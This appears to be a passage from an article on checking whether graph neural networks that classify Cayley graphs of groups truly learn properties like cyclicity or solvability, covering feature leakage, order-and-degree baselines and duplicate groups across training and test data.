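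The models that received precomputed statistics need a similar check. They recognised cyclic groups perfectly, but one of their inputs was the size of the group's smallest generating set, which is 1 exactly when a nontrivial group is cyclic. This number comes from the group's algebraic structure, not from the Cayley graph.

### Checks for a success on regular graphs

The first thing to check is which inputs differ between nodes of the same graph. On Cayley graphs, these can be distances from a chosen element, eigenvectors or random numbers, but not triangle counts or other structural features, which are the same at every node. Retraining the network with the same input at every node shows how much of its score depends on these differences. If renumbering the nodes and recomputing the features changes the predictions, the network also relies on arbitrary choices.

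A classifier that receives only the order and degree of each graph provides a baseline for the other classifiers. In Weissblat's studies it would have exposed the size rule, and in the census it would have shown how much the number of generators reveals about the label. A stricter test compares groups of equal order. For example, there are 13 groups of order 60, and A₅ is the only one that is not solvable. This test would also need generators chosen so that the degrees match, because with GAP's own generator lists the degree would identify A₅.

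Finally, the test data should not repeat the training data. BREC trains on the pair it tests, but showing that a network has learned a property requires new examples, and the same group can appear under two names. In the follow-up's test of nilpotency, C₂×D₅ was a test group, but the same group was in the training or validation data as D₁₀. GAP can return a group's number in its library, which identifies such duplicates for most orders up to 2,000. The graphs need a separate comparison because groups with different library numbers can have the same Cayley graph. For example, the triangular prism is a Cayley graph of both C₆ and S₃.
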